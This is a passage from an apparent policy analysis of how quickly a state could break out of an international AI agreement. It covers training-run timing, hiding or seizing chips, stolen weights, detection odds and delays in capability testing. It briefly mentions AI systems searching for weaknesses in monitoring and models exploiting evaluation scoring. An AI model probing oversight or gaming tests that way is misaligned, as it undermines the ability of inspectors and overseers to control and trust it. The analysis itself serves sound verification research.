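Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when this happens. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and must finish by time T, and that the computing power a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. If the developer buys its chips and starts at time S, the compute it gets by the deadline is:

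compute = H₀ × e^(g × S) × (T − S)

H₀ is the computing power that the budget buys at time zero. Starting later gives the developer better chips but less time to use them. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives a best run length, T − S, of 1/g. If only chips improve, at the rate Sevilla and colleagues used, this is 3.6 years. Better methods and growing budgets are further reasons to wait, and including them cut the figure to 6.5 months.

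Rahman uses this version with newer growth rates:

longest useful run = 1 / (g for hardware + g for software + g for investment)

At current rates, chip performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.37 a year, algorithmic efficiency by 3 and spending on frontier training runs by 3.5. The natural logarithms of these numbers are the continuous growth rates, 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25. They add up to about 2.67 a year, which makes the longest useful run about 4.5 months. For example, a developer that waits seven and a half months and then trains for four and a half gets about twice as much effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) as one that trains for the whole year.

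An agreement that slows progress makes longer training runs worthwhile. After corresponding with Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumes that their draft agreement would allow annual growth of 6% in hardware, 50% in software and 3% in investment. The longest useful training run would then be 740 days. Scher and colleagues intend the draft to stop progress in chips and algorithms altogether, but Rahman thinks a partial slowdown is more realistic.

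Epoch AI has since updated its estimate to 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. The new estimate leaves out growth in spending, because developers can add new chips in the middle of a run and so don't need to wait for a larger budget. This omission accounts for nearly all of the difference from Rahman's 4.5 months.

The limit on run length also implies a minimum number of chips. A state would need about 39,000 H100e to complete 10^27 FLOP in 740 days, or about 210,000 to complete it in 4.5 months. A state with a smaller stock would do better to wait than to start at once, so such a stock is less useful for breakout than the table suggests.

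The developer in the formula wants as much compute as possible by a deadline, while a government breaking a treaty wants to reach a particular capability as soon as it can. The same rule applies to both. If a run would take Y years starting today, a government that waits S years for better methods will finish after S + Y × e^(−g × S) years. It finishes earliest by waiting until the run would take 1/g years. If the run would already take less than that, starting immediately is fastest.

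A government with a fixed stock of chips can't benefit from better hardware or larger budgets, so only better methods can shorten its training run. The state with 10,000 H100e would need 7.9 years for its 10^27 run if it started now. If methods improve by 50% a year, it would finish soonest by waiting 2.9 years and then training for 2.5, which takes 5.3 years in total (the figures are rounded). It would comply with the agreement while waiting, so the other parties would have 2.5 years of illegal training to detect instead of 7.9. If the agreement stopped all progress in methods, waiting would gain nothing and the formula would set no limit on the length of the run.

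*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"*, a post on LessWrong, compares the formula with the lengths of past training runs. The runs fit all of the formula's upper limits except the shortest, but the data don't support its account of how developers choose a run length. This is a reason to treat 4.5 months and 740 days as rough guides when calculating breakout time. A state might accept an inefficient run because it had no other way to get the model.

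The risk of discovery also matters. Rahman notes that a longer run gives whistleblowers and intelligence agencies more time to expose it, while a faster run needs more chips and sites, which makes it more visible. The LessWrong post warns that very fast runs can escape periodic inspections. A state with a million H100e at a declared site could complete the 29-day run between two monthly visits.

### Where the comparison with uranium breaks down

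Nuclear breakout estimates start from a known quantity of material needed for a weapon, and the two official figures for plutonium differ only by a factor of two. There is no equivalent figure for AI. Scher and colleagues write that "nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous AI capability levels", and give this as a reason for setting their limit low.

Calculating breakout time requires an estimate of how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model, and existing laws don't provide one. Rahman lists thresholds of 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10^26 in California's SB 53, but these only determine when developers must test or report on their models. A US executive order in force until January 2025 required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. That thousandfold gap suggests that the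 compute required depends heavily on which danger an agreement is meant to prevent, so there may be no single "significant quantity".

The amount of compute needed is uncertain and may fall as methods improve. Reaching it also wouldn't guarantee success. A state with enough weapon-grade uranium has the material for a bomb, but a state that completes a 10^27 FLOP run might get a model without the dangerous capability and have to try again.

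Another difference is that training does not use up chips, whereas a state that wants a second bomb has to enrich more uranium. A state that trains a dangerous model on a million chips in 29 days can immediately use the same chips to run many copies of it, or to train a better one. Centrifuges can also be reused to make material for the next bomb, but they play no part in using a finished one. The Arms Control Association's point that one bomb is a poor deterrent therefore doesn't apply to AI, because a state with one dangerous model can run as many copies as its chips allow.

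### Stolen and copied weights

Because model weights are easy to copy, a state can also steal a dangerous model and skip the training run, apart perhaps from some post-training to adapt it. This shortcut has no good nuclear equivalent. At one byte per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters is a 3-terabyte file, which takes less than three days to send over a 100-megabit internet connection. Training it could have taken months on 100,000 chips. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original weights are still there, whereas stolen uranium would be missing from someone's stock.

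For a state that would steal a finished model rather than train one, the formula has to start with the time needed to get the model file. That time depends on the owner's security and the thief's skill, and it can't be determined by counting chips. An estimate based on training alone is therefore an upper limit on breakout time wherever a finished dangerous model exists.

If everyone has complied with a compute cap set low enough, there is no dangerous model to steal. Under a capability-triggered halt, a thief could steal the model that triggered it, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty doesn't require its owner to delete. If the testers called the halt early, though, the thief would still have to train the model further.

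A state can also learn from a rival's methods without stealing its weights. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country six months behind the leader that takes 12 months to reach a frozen frontier. Most of the country's initial progress comes from the leader's knowledge.

### Using an uncertain number to compare agreements

With 100,000 chips, the table gives training times from 29 days to almost eight years, depending on the required FLOP. That range is too wide to support a promise like John Kerry's "minimum of a year". But it may still be possible to say which of two agreements leaves a longer breakout time.

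Breakout times are easiest to compare when the agreements differ only in the number of chips. Suppose one agreement leaves a state with 100,000 H100e and another leaves it with 1 million. The compute needed to train a dangerous model is unknown but is the same under both, so the training run takes ten times as long under the first agreement whether the model needs 10^26 FLOP or 10^28. Adding 60 days to each for the other steps reduces the ratio, but the first agreement still has the longer breakout time. The difference is 26 days if the model needs 10^26 FLOP and about seven years if it needs 10^28.

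The comparison is also reliable when one agreement is worse than the other in every respect. If it leaves a state with more chips, better methods and a model closer to the dangerous capability, the state's breakout time will be shorter whatever the exact compute requirement.

A run cap and a capability-triggered halt are hard to rank when the cap leaves a state with more chips but the halt leaves it with less training to do. A run cap might leave a state with a million H100e but no advanced model, so it would still need the full 10^27 FLOP of training. A halt with a chip freeze might leave it with only 100,000 H100e but a model that needs just 10^26 FLOP more. Both runs would take 29 days. If the model left by the halt needed only 3 × 10^25 FLOP, its run would take nine days. If it needed 3 × 10^26, the run would take 87. The ranking therefore depends on how much training remains after the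 trigger, and nobody knows that amount.

One alternative is to compare how much a violator gains. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers an agreement most stable when defecting first adds the least to a country's chance of winning the AI race. This measure accounts for the other side's ability to catch up, which breakout time ignores. But it still requires an estimate of the chance of winning, which depends on the same unknown requirement and on how quickly the other countries respond.

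A ranking also doesn't show whether either agreement gives the other parties enough time to respond. Suppose they need six months. On the assumptions above, the agreement that leaves 100,000 chips gives them 350 days if a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP, but only 89 if it takes 10^26. It ranks above the million-chip agreement in both cases, but gives them enough time only in the first.

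## Breaking out from under a compute cap

Under a compute cap, the time left after detection depends mainly on which chips the violator uses. If a state seizes chips inspectors were watching, the other parties know almost at once, but the state may have hundreds of thousands of chips or more. If it uses chips it hid, nobody may know for months or years, but it will probably have far fewer and take longer to train a model.

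### Seizing declared chips

Under the MIRI draft, nearly all of a state's chips would sit in declared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how inspectors could monitor such sites using physical access to the chips, tamper-proof cameras, sensors on the power and network lines, and monitoring built into the chips. The inspectors would also re-run some of the declared work to check that it matched the records. Using these chips for a large banned run would require an overt breakout, in which the state expelled the inspectors or disabled their equipment, and the inspectors would notice this very quickly.

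The time left to respond then depends on how many chips the state was allowed to keep. If the run takes 10^27 FLOP and the other steps take 60 days, as before, breakout takes 350 days with 100,000 H100e and 89 days with 1 million. A strict stock cap could therefore give the other parties most of a year to respond, while a run cap could give them three months or less.

The start of an overt breakout might not be obvious to everyone. A government could blame the loss of the cameras on a power failure, or say it was keeping inspectors out because of a trade-secrets dispute. Other governments might then spend two weeks deciding whether to believe it. That delay would matter little in a 350-day breakout, but it would take up about a sixth of an 89-day one.

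The other parties would have more time to respond if the seized chips stopped working. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown the reliable last resort, because an operator can cut the power to every chip in a building from a single point. In an overt breakout, however, the operator answers to the state that is breaking the agreement and can turn the power back on. Koopmanschap and Barten don't model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, so their confidence in a shutdown doesn't cover this case. For the chips to stay off after the inspectors leave, the shutdown has to work from inside the chips or from somewhere the violator doesn't control.

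Four of the eight proposals compared include kill switches. Three include offline licensing, which requires a chip to renew a digital licence periodically to keep running at full speed. The length of the licence limits how much computing a violator can get from seized chips. A million H100e could do about 10^27 FLOP under a 30-day licence, enough for the whole training run, but only about a quarter of that under a seven-day licence. If the state first needed 30 days to replace slow network cables, both licences would have expired by the time training began.

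A state that holds the chips can also try to defeat these controls. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government. They discuss adding a secure processor that controls what the chip may do, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if it detects tampering. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. If governments signed an agreement before such a device was ready, the time left in an overt breakout would depend mostly on the number of chips and how much work it takes to reconnect them.

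Other governments could also disable the chips by sabotage. According to a report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, relatively cheap attacks could put today's top AI data centres out of action for months. A delay of that length would double the breakout time of a state with a million chips. But the report focuses on American security, and a government that planned to break an agreement could protect its own sites before it expelled anyone.

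### Finding hidden chips

To break out covertly, a state needs chips that inspectors don't control. Koopmanschap and Barten divide preventing this into three sub-problems. Inspectors have to stop monitored sites from doing banned work, which the paper calls preventing escape from the control regime. They also have to make sure every new chip goes to a monitored site and find any undeclared existing chips.

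New chips are fairly easy to control because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. Governments could halt production, and nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. A state might still steal chips in transit, but if it can't get new ones, its hidden stock can't grow after the agreement begins, and inspectors only have to find what it hid at the start.

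Koopmanschap and Barten argue that finding hidden chips is the first of these tasks to become infeasible as dangerous models need less compute. Inspectors who already monitor every chip can keep doing so when the limit falls, although more sites will matter and the cost will rise. But hidden sites will become harder to find, because a smaller site gives off less heat, employs fewer people, leaves fewer records and resembles many more ordinary buildings.

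| Hidden site | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres at least this large worldwide | Time for a 10^27 FLOP run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335 to 1,325 | 7.9 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, also common on hospitals and hotels | 1,325 to 30,000 | 79 years |
| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | Nothing noticeable; the site fits in a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000 | 790 years |

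Satellites can find the largest of these sites by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100e fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100e could belong to a supermarket. A site with 100 H100e uses about as much electricity as a mid-sized business, of which there are millions.

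Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100e. They caution that this figure rests on a single analysis by open researchers. That analysis shows that detection is possible at that size, but it doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, they cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. They say that active concealment is under-investigated and that what it could achieve remains very uncertain.

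Epoch AI's experience is a reason for more caution. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes its warning that many data centres below 100 MW escape its searches and could add up to significant computing power. A 100 MW site can hold about 100,000 H100e, ten times the size that satellites are supposed to detect reliably. Both claims can be true, because an analyst who may recognise a 10 MW data centre in a satellite image must first know where to look, and Epoch AI starts from news, rumours and existing databases. A treaty body able to examine a whole country would depend less on such leads.

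Satellites detect cooling equipment, so the 10 MW figure will also correspond to more computing as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one Google data centre has 199,000 H100e running on 237 MW, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. 10 MW supports about 8,400 H100e at the first ratio and about 23,000 at the second. A state that hid a 10 MW site full of the later hardware could finish a 10^27 FLOP run in about three and a half years instead of eight or nine. An agreement signed before those chips exist would avoid most of this problem, provided that new chips went to monitored sites.

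### Counting chips instead of searching for buildings

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than rely on detecting secret data centres. They argue that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, whereas covert sites may be hard to find and several smaller ones may be usable together. With an inventory of chips, inspectors can also put an upper limit on how many a state could have hidden, even if they don't know where the chips are.

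Public information already allows a rough inventory of frontier AI chips. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat that as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

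A limit that high isn't very reassuring, because a million H100e could complete a 10^27 FLOP run in 29 days. At a single site, though, they would need about a gigawatt of power, a hundred times the level at which satellites can reliably detect a data center. To stay hidden, the owner would have to split the chips among about a hundred linked sites of 10,000 each, all near the limit of detection, and keep every site secret.

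Inspectors could also know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house the chips for only 15% of the world's total, partly because it looked only for large sites. Governments could do much better by requiring sellers to hand over customer records and owners to declare their chips. They would still need to inspect the sites and count the chips, since a company could declare fewer than it had bought and say that the rest had failed or been resold.

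### Hidden work on declared chips

A state might declare all its chips but lie about what they are doing, for instance by recording banned training as ordinary inference. Scher and Thiergart describe a form of bookkeeping that would make this harder. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' activities, and inspectors check part of it by re-running the recorded work. The operator then has to show that the unverified chip-hours are too few for a banned run.

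The more chips a state may lawfully operate, the more accurate this bookkeeping has to be. Suppose inspectors can verify all but 1% of the work. In a stock of 100,000 H100e, the unverified work is equivalent to 1,000 chips running full time, which would take 79 years to complete a 10^27 FLOP run. In a stock of 5 million, it is equivalent to 50,000 chips, which would take 19 months. A stock cap therefore lengthens the time needed for this kind of covert breakout as well as for an overt one.

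Scher and Thiergart expect verification of this kind to be difficult. Re-running work requires a data centre that both governments trust with their secrets, which they call "a tall order". Inspectors could try to recognise training from a chip's power use, but a government could disguise it. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about slow network links, which the MIRI draft also uses. Inspectors might let 128 chips exchange data quickly within their group but only slowly with anything outside it. The unverified 1% would then consist of many small, poorly connected groups, which a state would find much harder to combine into one large run.

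### Plan A's hidden project

*Introducing Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most of these are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to the rest. If China hid the remaining 1.5% and used it to train the most dangerous military AI it could, the project calculates that China would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. Plan A belongs with the capability-triggered halts, but this part of its analysis applies to any agreement that puts known chips under inspection.

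Two other figures for the hidden stock have appeared in discussions of the plan. The first, 1.5 million H100e, is the forecasters' median estimate of what a competent Chinese effort could divert if it began a year before the agreement. Their 80% interval for what it could divert without the United States getting unambiguous evidence is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The second, 500,000 H100e, is the stock they gave the covert project in one branch of the story.

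The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029. The median of 1.5 million is 0.75% of that total and the 500,000 in the story is 0.25%, and both fall inside the interval. A hidden share of 1.5% would be 3 million H100e, slightly above the interval's upper end, which suggests that 98.5% is a cautious estimate of the share of chips inspectors would find. One of the forecasters has said that the 1.5 million doesn't account for detection. The 500,000 may be what remains after inspectors have found some of the chips, or it may represent a less successful diversion.

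The essay is also ambiguous about the 98.5%, which it applies to all existing chips in one place and to China's in another. If China owned a tenth of the scenario's chips, 1.5% of its stock would be only 300,000 H100e, and it would have to hide 15% to reach 3 million.

A covert project with 500,000 H100e could complete a 10^27 FLOP training run in about two months, but it is estimated to need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The two-month figure covers one run of an assumed size, by a developer that already knows how to do it. The longer estimate covers all the experiments and successive models needed to get from the AI available at signing to an intelligence explosion. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e go to AI research and development, which is 200 times what the covert project has. Which estimate is relevant depends on what the agreement is meant to prevent,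 and on how much research separates existing models from that outcome.

Readers challenged the longer estimate after the AI Futures Project published the scenario on LessWrong. One asked why the covert project would need until about 2044 to build superintelligence, when the pause began in 2030 and an unrestricted race would have taken only about another year. Plan A would also make nearly all AI research public, so the project could read about the methods it needed. One of the scenario's authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and that a covert project would have very little. The author agreed that published methods would help it. To limit that help, Plan A is designed to get most of its progress from additional compute, which a covert project can't copy.

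The reply explains why a hidden project would be slow, but not why it would take 14 years. If research slowed in proportion to the number of chips, work that takes a year with all the chips would take about 200 years with a two-hundredth of them. The forecasters must therefore expect the project to use its chips much more productively, or to learn a great deal from everyone else. Assuming somewhat more of either could shorten the estimate by years.

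Some readers thought better methods could make the comparison irrelevant. One expected researchers to find, and probably publish, a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another replied that around 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of compute. The first reader wanted to restrict publication and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. A critic responded that both governments would then know any very efficient method, and each could secretly use it. A different commenter compared the hidden chips with human brains. If a brain performs a thousand trillion operations a second, 1.5 million H100e would compute about as fast as 1.5 million brains. Nobody knows how to use chips as efficiently as that comparison implies, but it suggests that a hidden stock isn't small in absolute terms.

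Plan A says its authors had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain very uncertain. Its estimate of the hidden stock assumes that the United States carries out its policies competently. One author thinks the prospects are very good if the agreement starts about a year before AI can automate coding, but much more worrying if AI is already speeding up its own development when it starts.

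Fewer chips would be hidden under an agreement that began now. Between 0.1% and 1.4% of today's 20.2 million chips is about 20,000 to 280,000. If each counts as one H100e, a 10^27 FLOP run would take between a hundred days and four years.

### How soon would anyone notice?

Research on verification has focused far more on whether inspectors could find a violation than on how soon they would find it. Koopmanschap and Barten ask how small a site can be before inspectors are likely to miss it. They don't estimate how long a search would take, and they leave the question of how to respond to a violation for later work. In a breakout, finding only half of the hidden sites in the first month could be very valuable, whereas finding all of them after two years may be useless.

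The detection methods work at different stages of a violation. An inventory can reveal that chips are missing before the state has trained anything. Satellites and electricity records are little help at that stage, because chips in a warehouse use no power and need no cooling. They become useful when the state builds a data centre and switches it on, but by then it may be only months from finishing training. A state that hides its chips at signing can leave them switched off for years while better training methods reduce the compute it needs.

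Leaks and espionage can expose a project at any stage. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* considers whether an AI company could keep very rapid progress secret, and lists common reasons to think it couldn't: foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out, and the risk of a leak grows with the importance of the work and the number of people who know about it. A covert project that runs for years will also have to replace staff who leave, so more people will know about it each year.

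Smuggled chips are one real example of detection delay. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, enough for around 430 H100s at 2025 prices. C4ADS published the findings in September 2026, so the public learned of the shipments between eight months and more than three years after they took place. American officials may have known sooner, and treaty inspectors could demand records that a nonprofit can't. But a government hiding chips for a weapons-like project would take more care than most smugglers.

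Ownership can also be unclear for much larger purchases. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed, which imported $4.6 billion of goods between 2022 and 2025 and is reportedly Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia hardware, may have ultimate owners with ties to China. If all of that money went on H100s, it would have bought almost 150,000. Inspectors would have to settle many such cases to complete an inventory within the MIRI draft's 120 days.

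Developers can also train a model on chips spread across many distant sites, although this is less efficient than training it in one place. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) acknowledges that its draft treaty did not deal with this possibility well enough. The treaty already banned such networks, but an owner could keep each site below the 16 H100e limit and deny any wrongdoing if inspectors found a site. MIRI has now added a memory limit, under which any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also be registered and monitored. It calculates that the change would nearly double the cost of secret training at frontier scale and require five times as many sites.

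MIRI expects that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, each visited by technicians. Any of them could report it, and the treaty would offer them incentives and protection. The United States and China could also demand inspections, at random or on suspicion, and might find evidence at one site that led to the others. MIRI concludes that the operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret. However, MIRI is assessing its own proposal, and it relies on a simulation that extrapolates from published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. The argument from the number of people involved doesn't depend on the simulation's details, although it is weaker in a country where informants risk prison and can't easily leave.

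MIRI doesn't say how long discovery would take, and finding one site might not end the delay. Its owner could claim to be running a legal business. Other governments might then need months to find the rest of the network, or at least to gather enough evidence to persuade their allies. Plan A's estimate has a similar gap, since it counts the chips that China could divert before the United States has unambiguous evidence. American officials might be suspicious much earlier without being prepared to act.

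A simple model can turn a yearly chance of discovery into a chance of discovery in time. Let h be the rate of discovery per year, B the breakout time and R the time other governments need to respond. If h stays constant, the chance that they find the project during the response window is:

chance of discovery in time = 1 − e^(−h × (B − R))

The table uses a 10^27 FLOP run, 60 days for the other steps and six months for the response. Its two discovery rates are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real rate.

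| Hidden chips (H100e) | Breakout time | Response window | In time, if the chance of discovery is 50% a year | In time, if it is 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 8.1 years | 7.6 years | 99% | 55% |
| 30,000 | 2.8 years | 2.3 years | 80% | 22% |
| 100,000 | 350 days | 5.5 months | 27% | 5% |
| 500,000 | 4 months | None | 0% | 0% |

If a state hides 10,000 chips, the other parties have a reasonable chance of finding the project early enough, even with fairly poor intelligence. With 500,000 hidden chips, the project would take four months, so they would have to respond faster than that even if they discovered it on the first day. An overt breakout with 500,000 *declared* chips would also take four months. Secrecy would therefore help the state little against governments that take six months to act, but it could be decisive against governments that can act within weeks.

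The model probably overstates how safe from discovery a large hidden stock would be, because it uses the same yearly chance of discovery for 10,000 chips and 100,000. The larger stock needs more power, staff and suppliers, so someone is more likely to notice it. The assumption that the chance stays constant over time is also doubtful. Inspectors may have their best opportunity at the beginning, when sales records are recent and the state is still moving chips to secret sites. If they miss it, the yearly chance could fall, and the 8.1 years in the first row would offer less protection than it appears to.

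Plan A argues that monitoring would keep improving and that inspectors would very likely find a covert project of the size it assumes. In its scenario, better lie detectors and monitoring technology make both governments confident by 2040 that no such project exists. If that is right, a slow hidden project becomes easier to find the longer it runs. But those tools would have to arrive before the project finished, and a state with 100,000 hidden chips might need less than a year.

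## Breaking out from under a capability-triggered halt

Two intervals matter under a capability-triggered halt, and people often confuse them. Warning time runs from the last test that found no dangerous capability until a dangerous model exists, and it can pass without anyone breaking a rule. Breakout time runs from when a party breaches a halt already in force until that party has a dangerous model.

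Suppose testers clear a company's newest model in January and plan to test its successor in July. If the successor is already dangerous when it finishes training in May, the warning time is four months, and the company has complied with the agreement throughout. Suppose instead that the testers find the trigger capability in March and order a halt. If the state secretly resumes work in September and has a dangerous model by December, its breakout time is three months. Better inspections might expose the secret work, but they would not help in the first case, which calls for earlier tests or a lower trigger.

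The argument that a halt leaves less time to respond to a breakout than a compute cap does has three premises. First, when the halt begins, a party may lawfully hold all its chips, its staff and a model close to the dangerous level. Second, banned work looks much like work that is still allowed, so inspectors take longer to notice it. Third, little work is needed to turn the model that triggered the halt into a dangerous one. If all three are true, breakout takes little time, and much of that time passes before inspectors detect it.

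### What a party holds when the halt begins

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty and the MIRI draft both let a state keep its chips, so the size of its chip stock is a disadvantage of a halt only when the halt is compared with a cap on that stock.

The starting model makes more difference. A state violating a halt would start with the model that triggered it, rather than the mostly older models still available under the MIRI draft. The state's chips would also have been training models until the halt began, so it would not need the 30 days that the earlier examples allowed for reconnecting them.

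Banned methods could also help a violator. Plan A lets companies research new algorithms but requires them to publish them, and a consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique, argues that a violator could adopt all the banned algorithms almost at once. Forethought also expects more companies and countries to acquire the chips and software for a dangerous project during the 2030s. If ten projects each had an independent 5% chance of breaking the halt in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be about 40%.

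Some parties would start further behind. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's. If an American model triggered the halt, a Chinese violator would also have to make up those seven months, unless it stole the model's weights.

The premise fits current proposals well, but a treaty could change what parties keep. It could require the owner to delete the weights of the model that triggered the halt, or freeze the number of chips from the day of signing. Forethought leans towards banning the construction of more chips and factories, with capabilities rising slowly through better software. In *Additional research for Plan A*, a member of the AI Futures Project writes that a version of the plan based mainly on limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

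Limiting hardware has safety drawbacks. With plenty of compute, developers can use very large models that reason in readable text, which Forethought thinks are probably safer than smaller models whose reasoning people can't read. Better software is also more likely than chips to leak to secret projects. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer, but would start by limiting hardware because governments could add chips later much more easily than they could destroy them.

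### Telling banned work from permitted work

Inspectors learn of an overt breakout almost at once, whether the agreement is a compute cap or a capability-triggered halt. The difficulty of recognising banned work matters only when the violator tries to hide it.

Inspectors enforcing a run cap have to establish how much computation went into a model, but a halt that covers one risky model requires them to establish which model the chips are training. A data centre running at full load could be training another model that the institutes accept. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that outsiders can detect and measure computing power, but that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their models. Monitors added to existing hardware could report how much energy the chips use and how they communicate, but not what they are computing.

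A halt with a wider scope would be easier to verify. The version of the treaty in TIME stops all potentially unsafe training, so any large run during the pause would be suspicious, and inspectors could look for it as they would under a compute cap.

Small amounts of banned work would remain hard to find. Suppose, as before, that inspectors can verify all but 1% of what a million H100e are doing. The unverified 1% would need 7.9 years for a 10^27 FLOP run, but only 29 days to add 10^25 FLOP of training to a nearly dangerous model. Some improvements need no training. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, an essay on AI testing, argues that much of the practical improvement in AI during 2025 came from better harnesses. A harness, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is the software that gives a model tools and manages its work. A state could improve its harnesses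 during a halt with ordinary programming.

Close monitoring would remove much of this difficulty. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises Plan A, under which frontier training data centres would publish their activity, including model architectures and training methods, while data centres that serve customers would stay private. A violator would have to falsify the published record or work in the private centres, where inspectors could restrict the network links.

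Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. This matters because experts disagree widely about whether the technology can be built, and how long it would take and cost if so. The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives estimates for building verification into AI hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

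With good access, inspectors might discover a violation within days, a delay that would hardly matter if breakout took several months. But Forethought thinks that in the later years of Plan A, when there would be far more compute, a violator might get from the ceiling to superintelligence in weeks or even a day. A delay of several days could then be too long. These speeds come from the AI Futures Project's own forecast of how much AI research would speed up with more compute. The violator could also use millions of AI systems to search for weaknesses in the monitoring.

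### How far the trigger is from the danger

Whether much work remains depends on where the treaty sets the trigger. Call the distance between the trigger and the dangerous level the margin, measured in months of development at the lawful pace. Suppose testers examine models at regular intervals, developers keep working until the testers report, and the tests may miss some of what a model can do. In the worst case, a model only just passes a test that should have stopped it:

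shortest warning time = margin − missed capability

margin left when the halt begins = shortest warning time − test interval − reporting time

The table compares two testing systems. In one, testers examine models every month, report in two weeks and miss at most one month of progress. In the other, they test every six months, take two months to report and miss up to three months of progress.

| Margin | Left when the halt begins, monthly tests | Left when the halt begins, half-yearly tests |
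|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 months | None; the dangerous model is 5 months old |
| 12 months | 9.5 months | 1 month |
| 24 months | 21.5 months | 13 months |

With half-yearly tests and a six-month margin, the halt fails before anyone has had a chance to violate it, so stricter enforcement would make no difference. Requiring developers to stop work while they wait for results would help, because the reporting time would no longer use up part of the margin.

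A violator that resumed work at the lawful pace from before the halt would need about the time shown in the table. A government might go faster by pooling the chips of several companies. At twice the pace, it would need less than five months instead of 9.5. A secret project with fewer chips and people would be slower, and at a third of the pace it would need more than two years. The margin would shrink during the halt if research continued and chips accumulated, both of which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty allows.

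In the earlier examples, a violator of a compute cap needed 89 days with a million chips and 350 days with 100,000. A halt with a 12-month margin leaves about 290 days if tests are monthly and about 30 if they are half-yearly. These figures rest on different guesses for each agreement, so they can't establish a ranking. They do show that the claim is too general, because a halt with a wide margin and frequent tests could leave more time than a run cap that lets a state keep a million chips.

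### Jumps and delays in 2026

Nobody has operated a treaty trigger, but events in 2026 give some idea of how fast measured capabilities can rise and how long testers can take to report them.

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that humans can solve completely. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September with the foundation's standard harness. If a treaty had set its trigger at 30% and testers had checked only in March and September, they would have seen the best score go from 0.5% to more than twice the trigger.

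Astra also scored 99.9% on the same day with a different harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The choice of harness alone can therefore hide much of what a model can do.

Solving these puzzles isn't dangerous, though, and a score can jump while the underlying ability improves steadily. A model may score close to zero until it can solve the easiest puzzles, then solve many more after a modest improvement. The ARC-AGI-3 scores are good evidence that one test with a fixed pass mark makes a poor trigger, but much weaker evidence of how quickly a dangerous capability would appear.

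METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a human expert, that the model completes half the time. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and added it to its public results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May, between five and ten weeks later.

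A treaty body could expect results sooner than that. METR publishes an estimate only once the model is public, and says its work typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff first use a small set of practice tasks to choose a harness. They then launch six attempts at each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in total, and check for attempts that exploited the scoring. They often have to restart runs because tasks or software break. METR also skips some models. After the May update, its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a result.

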